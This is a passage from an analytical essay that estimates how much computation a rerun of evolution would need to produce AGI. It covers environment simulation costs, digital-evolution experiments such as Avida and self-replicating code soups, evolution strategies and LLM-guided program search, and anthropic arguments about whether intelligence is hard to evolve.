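The fourth row comes from a reply to Sempere that starts with a fixed amount of computation for the environment and works out what it could simulate. Cotra estimates that nervous systems perform 10^25 FLOP/s, so adding half as much for the environment would hardly change the total. Spread over the Earth's surface, that addition would give every 10-metre by 10-metre square a computer twice as powerful as the Minecraft one. But each square would hold about 200 million worms, so each worm's share would be 5,000 FLOP/s, half of what its own nervous system gets. The squares also can't run independently, because animals and water cross the borders.

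Neither extreme is a good description of what a rerun needs. A computer can work out the weather once for everybody, but it has to work out what each animal touches and how its body moves separately for each animal. So the dispute is really about the cost of one animal's body and senses. If that cost is b FLOP/s, the total for neurons, bodies and senses is

10^37 × (10^4 + b) FLOP

With b at 10^4 the requirement doubles, and with b at 10^5 it rises elevenfold. For example, 10^5 FLOP/s would be enough to simulate a worm made of a hundred segments, with each segment updated a hundred times a second at ten operations per update. That might be adequate for a crude worm on a flat surface, but not for one that pushes through wet soil, follows chemical traces and eats bacteria that are themselves evolving.

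Minecraft is a poor guide to b for worms. More than 90% of the computing speed of the machine that runs it comes from the graphics card, which draws pictures for human eyes, and *C. elegans* has no eyes. Counting only the main processor would cut the per-animal total to about 4 × 10^47 FLOP. But the game simulates hardly any of the chemistry and fluid motion that a worm's life depends on. The compute needed to simulate a worm's surroundings could therefore be far below Minecraft's or above it.

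The problem mostly disappears for animals with large brains. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a human brain does 2,000 times as much computation as the Minecraft machine. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* estimates that several partial reruns of evolution, including one with a million generations of a billion mammals, would take 10^39 to 10^43 FLOP. For the mammals, that is at least 10^24 FLOP per life, or about 30 years of a human-sized brain. Adding a Minecraft computer for each mammal would raise the low estimate by only 0.05%. But a rerun that begins with mammals needs a design for the first mammal's brain, and the earlier search that produced that design includes worms and other animals with small brains, for which the problem remains.

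### Simulating every atom

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a post from the blog My Brain's Thoughts, goes much further and counts atoms. Its reasoning begins with a difference between learning and evolution. When a child learns, the brain's operations tend to improve the brain, so it makes sense to count them and ignore the heart. Selection improves DNA instead, and digestion and the weather affect how many offspring a worm leaves just as its neural activity does. The post concludes that a count of evolution's computation should include everything, down to the level of molecules:

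10^28 atoms per person × 10^10 people × 10^6 for other life and the environment × 1 FLOP/s per atom × 10^16 seconds = 10^60 FLOP

The post gives 10^40 atoms and a total of 10^70, but its factors multiply to 10^44 atoms and 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt also correct the total to 10^60.

The calculation assumes that molecular detail is both necessary and sufficient, a question the post leaves for deeper analysis. It also counts only one operation per atom per second, which the post calls a significant underestimate. Programs that simulate molecules typically advance in steps of about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second, so even one operation per atom per step would raise the total to 10^75. Ahuja and Schmidt add that the computation required grows faster than the number of atoms, because the atoms affect one another. They also find the factor of 10^6 arbitrary. For scale,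 10^44 atoms is roughly the number in the atmosphere and about a thousandth of the number in the oceans.

A bound this high is no use for forecasting, and the post's author sees little reason to think anyone will reach it, since human brains already exist to learn from. The post is right that selection acted on whole organisms in their surroundings, but that doesn't mean a search has to reproduce all of that. The air a hundred metres above a worm affects it through temperature and moisture, which a program can represent with a few numbers. Biological cases are harder, because cells and immune systems solve difficult problems without neurons. If some of those problems shaped the evolution of brains, leaving them out could matter.

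### Cheaper worlds

Cotra considered the computation needed to run environments and decided not to add a term for it. She argues that supplying text, images and video takes almost no computation compared with running a large model, and that some abstract mathematical environments might also need little computation while being rich enough to support very intelligent agents. She is less sure about training in a simulated world with complex physics or other creatures, but still thinks the model would probably account for most of the computation. Her evidence is that video-game agents used about as much computation as the games they played, and that larger agents could still improve at the same games. If agents have to deal with other intelligent agents, copies of the same model can fill all the roles.

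Go is better evidence for her view than for Sempere's. Simulating the game takes almost no computation compared with running the network, and a program that plays against itself gets a harder opponent each time it improves. But programmers chose games like Go partly because they take little computation to run, and nobody has yet evolved a human-level mind in one. Copies of a single model may also be a poor substitute for millions of species that adapt to each other. Recorded data has a different weakness, since it cannot show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

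An engineer can also design the environment to select for intelligence, which nature did not do. Cotra notes that animal populations were as large as their niches could support, and probably far larger than an efficient search would need. She also thinks designers could build environments that test the desired behaviour more cleanly than survival does. Smaller populations would greatly reduce the computation needed for bodies and senses. With 10^13 animals instead of 10^21, a Minecraft computer for each would take 5 × 10^40 FLOP, which is below the anchor. But 10^13 animals might not be enough for the search, because a smaller population also produces fewer useful mutations in each generation.

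The level of detail can also vary from place to place. A program could simulate a patch of soil coarsely until an animal arrives, provided it keeps a record of any burrows that earlier animals dug. Ahuja and Schmidt considered simulating only what the sharpest senses among our ancestors could detect, on the assumption that finer detail wouldn't have affected them, but recognized that microorganisms shaped human evolution without any ancestor perceiving them.

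Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours looking for the simplest world that could produce intelligent life, then gave up, partly because the exercise seemed to defeat the purpose of the anchor. Evolution is a persuasive guide because it is known to have worked once, in the world as it was. Each simplification reduces the computation needed for a rerun but also makes the rerun less like the process that worked. Someone who relies on a stripped-down world is therefore guessing which features of nature mattered, and that guess cannot be checked against the historical record.

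A learned world model might also save computation. This is a neural network that predicts, from recorded examples, what an agent will perceive after each action, so nobody has to write out the physics. It can leave out detail that doesn't affect the prediction. But a model that generates each observer's view separately needs more computation as the number of observers grows, which is a problem with 10^21 worms. Its predictions may also be wrong when evolving animals do something its examples didn't cover.

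Someone also has to find an environment that teaches the right things. *AI-GAs* (2019) proposes algorithms that would produce general AI automatically. It lists generating effective learning environments as one of three essential parts, and notes that researchers had done little work on it. If the algorithm had to try a thousand environments at full length to find a good one, the total computation would be a thousand times larger. Shorter trials would take less computation, but they might miss environments whose benefits appear late.

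It isn't obvious that a rerun of evolution would need to simulate bodies. In *Glamour muscles*, Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) see no difference in principle between choosing actions in physical space and choosing them in an abstract space such as language. They think bodies seem important for intelligence because of particular facts about living bodies, which a machine doesn't capture just by having a body. If language is enough, a rerun could leave bodies out and use less computation. It would need more computation if those facts are essential, because the simulation would have to include more biology than a jointed figure in a game does.

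### The space of brain designs

Unlike the others, Lin's remaining item, the space of designs, may not be solved by more computation. An evolutionary algorithm can find only the brain designs that its programmer's method of describing them can represent. Lin doubts that anyone can yet specify the right space, because signals in brains run both forwards and backwards through a complicated network, the rules by which activity changes from moment to moment seem more complex than those of artificial networks, and a brain's structure can change during life.

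Existing searches show how much the choice of search space matters. Google Research's *Using Evolutionary AutoML to Discover Neural Network Architectures* (2018) describes experiments that evolved networks from simple beginnings, with no expert input once a run had started. But experts had invented the components, such as convolutions, which apply the same small filter all over an image. After its first paper, the team shrank the search space further to make it more manageable. With good components, a search needs much less computation, but it can't find any design that requires different ones.

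A search through a large space can be quick if it gets good feedback at each step. A hundred letters of DNA allow 10^60 sequences, for example, but at most a hundred single-letter changes separate any two of them. Lin's argument instead casts doubt on the assumption that the space contains a workable design and that useful steps lead to it. Both were true of the space that evolution searched in nature, but they might not be true of an engineer's.

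A commenter under Lin's post described the disagreement as a difference in intuitions. According to the commenter, Lin gives about a 50% chance that the brain depends on some special architecture that an imitation of evolution would miss even with 10^44 FLOP, and Cotra gives 10%. The commenter thought 5% was generous. In 2026, Scott Alexander judged that Cotra's headline date now looked too late. This is some evidence for the lower figures, because progress would probably have been slower if AI had been missing an essential ingredient. But it bears mainly on whether engineers need the brain's architecture, and only slightly on whether a rerun of evolution would find it.

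### Whether 10^41 is still an upper bound

The estimate of 10^41 FLOP would be a strict upper bound only if simulating bodies, senses and surroundings took almost no computation, or if an engineer could cut at least as much computation elsewhere as they added. Nobody has shown either. Cotra did not treat the figure as a hard limit. She disagreed with researchers who would say that AI needs substantially more computation than brains performed over the course of evolution, but she thought the evolution hypothesis should give their view substantial weight.

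The figure is still a reasonable guess at how much compute an efficient rerun might need, because savings from smaller populations and better tests could easily offset the compute used by a coarse environment. For someone who thinks each worm might need a world that takes as much compute as Minecraft, about 10^49 is a safer number. Even that much compute would not guarantee success, because the estimate assumes that such a world is rich enough and that the space of designs contains a mind.

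Even with enough operations, a rerun might not finish in time. Each generation has to follow the last, so extra machines can test more animals at once but can't run later generations early. To fit 10^16 seconds of evolution into ten years, a simulation has to run about 30 million times faster than real time. A hundredth of a second in the simulated world would then last a third of a nanosecond, in which light travels ten centimetres. Computers simulating neighbouring patches of ground could hardly exchange data that fast, so a practical rerun would have to use far fewer generations than nature did, whatever its budget.

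How much this should change a forecast depends on how much the forecast relied on evolution. Sempere suggested a shift of around 0.1% for people who keep careful track of their timelines and don't particularly care about the evolution anchor. He suggested around 10% for those who would move all the weight Cotra gave it to much later dates, and possibly much more for anyone who had relied mainly on the anchor.

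## What evolution on computers has achieved

Whether repeating evolution on a computer could take much less than 10^41 FLOP depends largely on S, the factor by which a better search reduces the computation needed. Nobody has measured S for the evolution of minds. But researchers have spent decades evolving simpler things on computers, and a few of their results show how much a particular improvement to a search helps.

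### What natural selection wastes

Shulman and Bostrom list several reasons natural selection is inefficient at producing intelligence. Most selection acts on traits other than intelligence. Even when intelligence helps an animal, a better brain uses more energy and may take longer to mature, and an animal that will probably die young has little time to benefit from learning. A population can also get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse even though a much better design exists further away. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always killed their carriers, and it doesn't exploit the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects. An engineer could avoid much of this, for example by setting tests that gradually become harder and skipping changes known to be fatal.

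Some items on the list probably account for little of the 5 to 25 orders of magnitude that Shulman and Bostrom thought an engineer might save. Skipping embryos that die before they grow a nervous system would save nothing, because they add nothing to Cotra's 10^41 FLOP. Even if nine in ten brains belonged to animals with fatal inherited defects, skipping them all would save only one order of magnitude. Getting past local optima could save far more, because a search that is stuck at one may stay stuck however long it runs.

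Some people argue that evolution is not a dumb, slow algorithm. Bacteria can take up DNA that has already worked in other bacteria, and their environment affects when they do. Larger organisms protect their DNA from random damage and have more sophisticated ways of producing variation. Natural selection acts on every effect a gene has in the real world, whereas a program selects only on what its fitness function measures. On this view, random mutation is only the crudest part of the process, and evolution has had a very long time to improve the rest.

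This objection matters because the 10^41 FLOP figure already reflects any mechanisms that made natural evolution more efficient than plain random mutation, so a programmer who relies on random mutation alone could do worse than nature. S would then be less than 1, and the requirement would go up.

### A test of stepping stones in Avida

Avida is a system for studying digital organisms, which are short programs that copy themselves imperfectly and compete for processor time. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used it in 2003 to find out whether a complex function can evolve when simpler ones earn no reward. Their procedure worked like this:

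1. The experimenters filled a grid with 3,600 copies of a hand-written program of 50 instructions. Fifteen of the instructions made the program copy itself, and the other 35 did nothing.
2. The computer ran all the programs side by side, and each copied itself one instruction at a time.
3. Each copied instruction had a 0.25% chance of turning into a different one. Each new program also had a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one.
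4. Any program that correctly performed one of the rewarded logic functions received more processor time, so it copied itself sooner.
5. Each new program replaced either its parent or one of its parent's neighbours. The population stayed at 3,600, and programs that copied themselves faster became more common.
6. The cycle continued for about 16,000 generations, measured at the original program's pace.

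The hardest of the nine functions, EQU, compares two strings of 32 binary digits and outputs a 1 wherever they match. Avida's programs have only one logic instruction, NAND, which outputs a 0 where both inputs are 1 and a 1 everywhere else. EQU takes at least five NANDs in the right arrangement, and the shortest program Lenski and colleagues could write for it has 19 instructions. A function's reward doubled with each NAND it needed, so the simplest functions doubled a program's processor time and EQU multiplied it by 32.

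| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and six or seven of the others | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tested more programs, an average of 21.5 million each compared with 12.2 million when every function earned a reward. With all nine rewards, one population evolved EQU for every 27 million programs tested. With only the EQU reward, no population evolved it in about 1.1 billion programs, so the true rate was very probably below one in 360 million. The intermediate rewards therefore made the search at least ten times as efficient. The real factor could be much larger, because we can only estimate a minimum when every population failed.

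There are about 5.6 × 10^70 possible programs of 50 instructions, yet evolution succeeded after tens of millions of trials. This shows that the size of a search space matters little when useful steps lead through it. In the work listed in the second row of the table, Lenski and colleagues removed the reward for each simpler function, and for each pair of them, in turn. At least one population still evolved EQU each time, so no single step was essential.

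Some of the necessary steps were harmful. In one population that Lenski and colleagues traced in detail, EQU appeared after 111 steps, of which 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The step just before EQU destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and more than halved its fitness. When the experimenters reversed that mutation, the program could no longer perform EQU. A search that discarded every candidate worse than its parent would have missed this route, so some of the apparent waste in natural selection may be useful.

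Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had biased the result by rewarding intermediate steps. They answered that evolutionary theory requires complex features to build on simpler ones that are also useful. That is a good answer for biology, but a forecast of AGI also depends on whether such a path leads to human intelligence and whether an engineer would know which abilities to reward along the way. Avida's designers could list all the simple logic functions in advance, but no one has a comparable list of abilities for evolving human intelligence.

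### Self-copying programs from random code

Avida and Tierra, an earlier system built by Thomas Ray, both start with a program that can already copy itself. Tierra did not reward programs for performing tasks. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), its mutated programs competed for processor time and memory, and some evolved into parasites or formed symbiotic relationships.

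In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested whether self-copying programs would appear without a hand-written ancestor. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes and treated each as a program in a modified version of Brainfuck, a minimal programming language. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are commands. In each round the computer joined random pairs of programs, ran each pair as a single program that could overwrite itself, and split the result in two again. Self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs, even though there was no fitness function. The self-copying program that the paper analyzes in detail was a palindrome, so it still worked after copying itself backwards.

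The researchers concluded that self-copying programs arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other. These programs took over about as often without random mutation. Only three of 1,000 runs lasting 128 rounds produced a takeover, so lucky starting strings could not explain most takeovers. In a talk covered by Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial*, Agüera y Arcas said that the merging of cooperating organisms drives evolution's creativity, and that random mutation and natural selection are only part of how evolution works.

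A reanalysis that he co-wrote weakens the experimental support for this. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, developed a test that detects a self-copying program as soon as it appears, without waiting for it to take over. They used it to compare interaction in the soup with drawing random strings. The table gives the average number of programs each method tested before finding one that could copy itself.

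| Source of the programs | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that the soup's programs write | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them commands | 450,000 |
| The same, with the number 64 added to the commands | 94,000 |

By this count, the last method is 53 times as efficient as the soup. Knierim and colleagues give a factor of 25, apparently because they counted each interaction in the soup as a test of one program, although it tests two. They also found that changing only a small share of the bytes at a time, as mutation does, could beat the soup if the new bytes came from the right distribution.

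Interaction still let successful programs spread, which random sampling can't do. When the researchers blocked programs from building up long chains of copied material, self-copying programs still appeared but no longer took over. The researchers still believe that biology gains a lot from combining genetic material from different organisms, but they no longer think that interaction in this soup is a good model of that process, and they call finding a good one an open problem. This supports the view that nature has search methods that programmers have not yet matched.

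The table also shows how much an engineer's knowledge can help. Between the second row and the last, the researchers used more commands and made the number 64 common. Each program is 64 bytes long, so a copying program needs that number to line up its copy with its neighbour. Together these changes made random sampling about 300 times as efficient. But the researchers already knew what a self-copying program needs, and an engineer trying to evolve a mind would not have comparable knowledge.

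The choice of language can matter even more. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues repeated the experiment with SUBLEQ, a language that has only one instruction but can express any computation. No self-copying program appeared in billions of executions. The shortest one they could write by hand took 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language. Any particular string of 25 bytes comes up by chance about once in 10^60 tries, though other strings might also work. When the researchers put a hand-written self-copying program into the soup, its copies often took over quickly. So a language may be able to express self-copying programs and let them spread, but still make them very unlikely to arise by chance.

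### Why artificial worlds stop producing novelty

An artificial system is open-ended if it can keep producing new forms, much as life on Earth has for billions of years. Tierra and Avida did not show open-ended evolution. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call Tierra's dynamics limited but interesting. In one of their own experiments, which used a single long strip of code, the self-copying programs kept changing but stayed broadly alike.

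Evolution in Avida levels off because a program that performs all nine functions has earned every available reward, and can improve further only by copying itself more efficiently. Adding more functions would postpone this, but someone has to think of them. In nature, organisms create new problems themselves. Taller plants, for example, give climbing animals places to live, and those animals become food for others. Tierra's parasites were a small example of this, but its world contained little besides processor time and memory, so there were few other ways to survive.

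Selection for fast copying can also work against complexity. If a program gains nothing by doing more, extra instructions only slow its copying. In the long-strip experiment, the shortest self-copying programs tended to be very stable, while longer ones kept changing. Many simulations also fix how organisms reproduce, so evolution can alter the mutation rate but can't produce something like sexual reproduction.

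The artificial worlds have also been tiny. Avida's 3,600 organisms ran for thousands of generations, while Cotra assumes 10^21 animals over hundreds of millions of years. More computation will help if artificial worlds run out of novelty because they are small, but not if they lack an ingredient that nobody has identified. In that case, a project could use 10^41 FLOP on a world that stopped producing anything new early on. We can't tell from the experiments on Avida and the soups which explanation is true at larger scales.

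### Estimating a gradient by trial and error

Modern AI mostly avoids evolutionary search. Neural networks learn through backpropagation, which runs the network on some examples, measures the error, and works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect that error. These slopes, one for each parameter, make up the gradient. Calculating the gradient takes about twice as much computation as running the network once, however many parameters there are.

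Evolution strategies estimate the same list without looking inside the network. The computer makes N altered copies by adding random noise to every parameter, and scores each copy. It then moves the original parameters towards the noise that went with good scores and away from the noise that went with bad ones. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, give a formula for the estimate that amounts to this:

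gradient ≈ (1 / (N × σ)) × (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + F_Nε_N)

Each ε is a list of random numbers, one per parameter; σ sets the size of the changes; and F is the score of the copy with that noise. The method needs only scores, so it also works where backpropagation doesn't, such as when a tiny change in a parameter makes the score jump. It is also easy to run on many machines at once. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) divided the trials among more than a thousand processors and took ten minutes to train a simulated humanoid to walk. The processors had to send each other only the scores, because each could regenerate the others' random numbers.

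The drawback is that each trial changes every parameter at once and returns a single score. Suppose raising one parameter would improve the score. Copies in which the noise raised it will do slightly better on average, but the noise in the other parameters also affects their scores, so a single trial can't show which parameter was responsible. Averaging over many trials cancels out the effects of the other parameters, but this takes more trials when there are more parameters.

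We can work out how many trials are needed in a simple case, where the score changes in direct proportion to each parameter. With d parameters, the estimate from one trial has a variance of d + 1 times the squared length of the gradient. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) gives the same factor as mn + 1, for a layer whose parameters form a grid of m rows and n columns. Averaging N trials divides the variance by N, so the random error shrinks to the size of the gradient only when N is about as large as d.

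A search can still make progress with a worse estimate if it takes small steps. If the fitness function curves equally in every direction, then the best step based on N trials makes, on average, this fraction of the progress of a step based on the exact gradient:

N / (N + d + 1)

For a network with a billion parameters, an evolutionary algorithm that uses a thousand trials per step makes about a millionth as much progress per step as following the exact gradient. Running the network and calculating that gradient takes about as much computation as three trials, so backpropagation makes roughly 300 million times as much progress for the same computation. This saving of eight or nine orders of magnitude is well inside Shulman and Bostrom's range.

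Using that number directly for S would be a mistake. Natural selection adjusts genes, which don't specify each connection in a brain, so the number to compare with d may be much smaller than the number of connections. Parameters that hardly affect the score also don't slow the search much. Backpropagation needs a score that changes smoothly with the parameters, and an animal's survival is not such a score. Backpropagation also only adjusts the parameters of a network someone has already designed, while evolution had to find the design as well.

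### Evolution strategies on large models

Until recently, researchers used evolution strategies only on networks with up to a few million parameters. Sarkar and colleagues made the approach practical for much larger networks with a method called EGGROLL, which builds the noise for each layer from two short lists of random numbers. A layer with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has almost 17 million parameters, but EGGROLL needs only 8,192 random numbers for each trial. According to the formula in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, this adds only about 0.1% to the variance for a layer of that size. For models with a billion parameters, EGGROLL made training about a hundred times faster than ordinary evolution strategies because each trial takes less computation. The number of trials needed stays about the same.

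Sarkar and colleagues also trained a small language model from scratch this way to predict text one character at a time, with populations ranging from 2 to 1,048,576. With the largest population, the model reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a model that learned from the same amount of data by backpropagation. With the smallest population, it did much worse. The two models had different designs, so this doesn't show that evolution strategies are the better training method. Evolution strategies also took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as backpropagation.

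Evolution can also start from a model that has already learned a great deal. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used a population of only 30 to adjust seven trained language models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. The models solved arithmetic puzzles, such as making 950 from the numbers 100, 50, 6 and 3 (one answer is 100 × (6 + 3) + 50). The table compares the results for three of the models with the best result that reinforcement learning, the usual method, achieved on each.

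| Model | Before training | Best reinforcement learning | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Evolution strategies did best on all seven models. This is surprising, because Qiu and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which the difficulty of searching parameters directly grew with the square of their number, and thirty trials are too few to measure how each of billions of parameters affects the score. The most likely explanation is that a trained model needs to change in only a few ways to do well at these puzzles, and other random changes hardly affect its score.

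The comparison with reinforcement learning also favors evolution strategies more than it appears to. Reinforcement learning uses backpropagation, but it has to learn from trial answers which outputs to encourage, so it relies on noisy estimates, as evolution strategies do. Backpropagation gets far more information from each run when the right output is known for every example, as when a model learns to predict text. All seven models had gained most of their abilities through backpropagation on huge amounts of human text before the evolutionary search began. The results are therefore little evidence of how much computation it would take to evolve such abilities from nothing.

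### Language models that propose the mutations

In AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, a language model takes the place of random mutation. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the procedure. A person first writes expert instructions for the task, a starting program, and an evaluator that scores new versions. The system then gives the language model earlier programs to modify, runs and scores the results, and adds the best working ones to a database, from which it picks the programs for the next round. To avoid getting stuck, it can divide the population into separate groups or keep different kinds of programs as well as the highest-scoring ones.

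*Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026) credits AlphaEvolve, which uses this method, with measurable improvements on long-standing problems, including matrix multiplication. For some problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the system evolved programs that search for a solution rather than the solution itself. The slow language model then only has to design the search, which ordinary computers can run many times.

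Other groups soon built their own versions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that performed competitively on one set of algorithm-design tasks using a single freely available language model. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applies a similar system to the problem of how many ones a grid of zeros and ones can contain without forming a forbidden pattern. The language model in AlphaEvolve needs no training on the specific problem because it can already program.

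Systems that use a language model to evolve programs don't test blind evolution, because the model has already learned from a vast amount of human code and writing. A random change to a program usually breaks it, but the model can suggest a change that a programmer might have thought of. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) treats the models as mutation operators with knowledge of the subject. People also choose the problem, the starting point and the test.

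Two papers offer some evidence of how much human knowledge matters. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) found that a shortage of good ideas can limit such a search, and that adding a research step before the model writes code gave clear improvements over evolution alone. *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* compares versions of a system with different amounts of added knowledge, from none to retrieval from a collection of specialist texts. But even the version with none uses a language model trained on human text, so a test of blind search would have to replace the model with random changes and keep everything else the same.

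The same loop can evolve the agent that runs it. A coding agent consists of a language model and ordinary software that controls what input the model gets, which tools it can use and how it checks its work. The agent can propose changes to this software, and the system can keep the versions that do best on a set of test problems. This is closer to biology than AlphaEvolve's usual tasks, because the agent that evolves also produces the variation. But if only the software changes, the language model and the human knowledge it started with stay the same.

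In the formula for the total requirement, the saving from such a model belongs mostly in H, the head start, rather than S. AlphaEvolve's success is therefore not evidence that blind evolution would work with 10^41 FLOP or any other amount. It may still be better evidence than Avida about when AGI will arrive, since AI developers have no reason to search blindly when they can start from what people already know. They can also use these systems to improve AI itself. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites KernelFoundry, which evolves low-level programs for graphics processors, the chips on which developers train most large models. Faster programs make training cheaper, and a better model may then generate better changes.

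What this approach can achieve depends on the evaluator. Matrix multiplication suits AlphaEvolve because a computer can quickly check whether a program gives the right answer and count the steps it takes. Developers have no equally quick and reliable test of whether a change makes a system better at running a company or choosing a research question. If the evaluator measures the wrong thing, improving the source of mutations will only produce programs that exploit the mistake sooner.

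## Whether Earth was lucky

Every estimate so far describes evolution on Earth, where we know it produced people. If most planets like Earth never produce anything as intelligent, a single rerun would probably fail too, and its computation would understate the amount needed for success. Multiplying by L, the average number of Earth-sized attempts per success, corrects for this. In Shulman and Bostrom's Non-hard Intelligence case, L is close to 1, so Cotra's 10^41 FLOP needs little correction. In their Hard Intelligence case, L is 10^1000, which raises the requirement to about 10^1041 FLOP.

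Shulman's slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, illustrate the observation selection effect by comparing intelligence with the sonar of bats and dolphins. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would probably live on a planet without it, so finding it here is evidence that it is fairly easy. Suppose we think it equally likely that sonar appears on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers like us. Once we find it on Earth, the second possibility is 100 times as likely as the first. Intelligence is different because every civilisation will find that it evolved on its own planet, however hard it is to evolve.

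It seems to follow that our existence is no evidence about L. But that depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist, and philosophers disagree about this.

### Two assumptions about observers

The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) holds that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, the group you count yourself among, such as humans or evolved intelligent beings. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that, because you exist, you should favour hypotheses on which many observers exist, other things being equal.

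Shulman and Bostrom compare the two with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see into another room. You know all this, and then you learn that your room is one of the first ten. The table gives the probability you should assign to heads.

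| Assumption | Before you learn your room number | After you learn it is between 1 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA alone | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SSA with SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

Under SSA alone, you start at even odds because everyone who exists begins in your situation, whichever way the coin fell. After heads, all ten people are in the first ten rooms, but after tails only ten in a thousand are, so your room number favours heads by 100 to 1. Under SIA, you start by thinking tails 100 times as likely, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Your room number then cancels this exactly, leaving even odds.

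One attraction of SIA is that the choice of reference class mostly doesn't matter. Under SSA alone, it can change the answer. If your reference class contains only people who have already learned that they are in the first ten rooms, the evidence no longer favours heads, and your probability of heads stays at 1/2. Another attraction, which Shulman mentions, is that a group does well by betting according to SIA. If everyone bets a dollar on tails at even odds before learning their room number, together they lose $10 if the coin lands heads and win $1,000 if it lands tails.

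### Why SIA favours easy evolution, and at what price

If the reference class is evolved civilisations, SSA supports the suspicion that our own existence is no evidence of how easily intelligence evolves, because every member of that class comes from a planet where evolution succeeded, in both the Hard and the Non-hard scenario. SIA strongly favours the Non-hard scenario. There would be 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us in that scenario, so someone who began undecided between the two should end up thinking it 10^1000 times as likely as the Hard one.

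For someone who accepts SIA, no ordinary evidence could outweigh its support for the view that intelligence is not hard to evolve. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, even if everything else we knew made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable as the alternative, that person should still happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false.

However, SIA doesn't favour the view that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. Under SIA, only observers whose experiences match ours count, and we live on a 4.5-billion-year-old planet in a galaxy with no visible aliens. If intelligence evolved quickly and reliably, few civilisations would arrive as late as we did, and an older one might have settled Earth first. SIA also makes it much more likely that we live in a computer simulation, because an advanced civilisation could run huge numbers of simulated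 people with our experiences. Once there are enough civilisations to use most of the available resources for such simulations, additional civilisations don't add many observers. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA is compatible with human-level intelligence being some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system. Someone who accepts SIA can therefore dismiss an L of 10^1000, but not an L of 1,000.

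One objection to SIA is that it settles a question about biology with almost no biological evidence. More strangely, if you give any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like you, SIA makes you certain that you live in one. Shulman says in his slides that SIA requires "much counterintuitive bullet-biting", and Ege Erdil, whose energy calculation put evolution at 10^45 FLOP, doesn't think SIA is justifiable. Anyone who rejects it needs evidence from Earth's history that is still informative despite the selection effect.

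### Intelligence that evolved more than once

The selection effect guarantees that we will find intelligence among our own ancestors, but not in animals outside our line, such as octopuses. So if a mental ability also evolved in such animals, that is evidence that it isn't terribly hard to evolve, just as it was with sonar.

Octopuses, one of Moravec's examples, separated from our line at least 560 million years ago and have since evolved good memories and tool use. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago, and our last with elephants about 100 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom mention a crow named Betty who, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Since several lines evolved abilities like these independently, getting from primitive nervous systems to a crow's intelligence seems unlikely to have taken extraordinary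 luck.

Later research on birds strengthens the case. According to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, a 2025 review, crows and parrots match chimpanzees in cognitive ability, although their forebrains are built quite differently and their brains weigh 1 to 25 grams, compared with about 400 grams for chimpanzees. *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* (2021) describes how the pallium, the part of the brain that includes the mammalian cortex, evolved separately in birds and mammals from a smaller, simpler version in their shared ancestor.

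It was still possible that both groups had inherited a common plan for building the important circuits. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, 2025) tested this by tracing how circuits with the same function develop in chicks, geckos and mice. The neurons formed at different times and in different regions of the embryonic brain. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), co-author Marco Grillo compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats, which do the same job but develop in radically different ways. Fernando García-Moreno, who worked on this study and a companion study of bird brains, said in a release from the Achucarro research centre that most excitatory neurons have evolved in new and different ways in each species.

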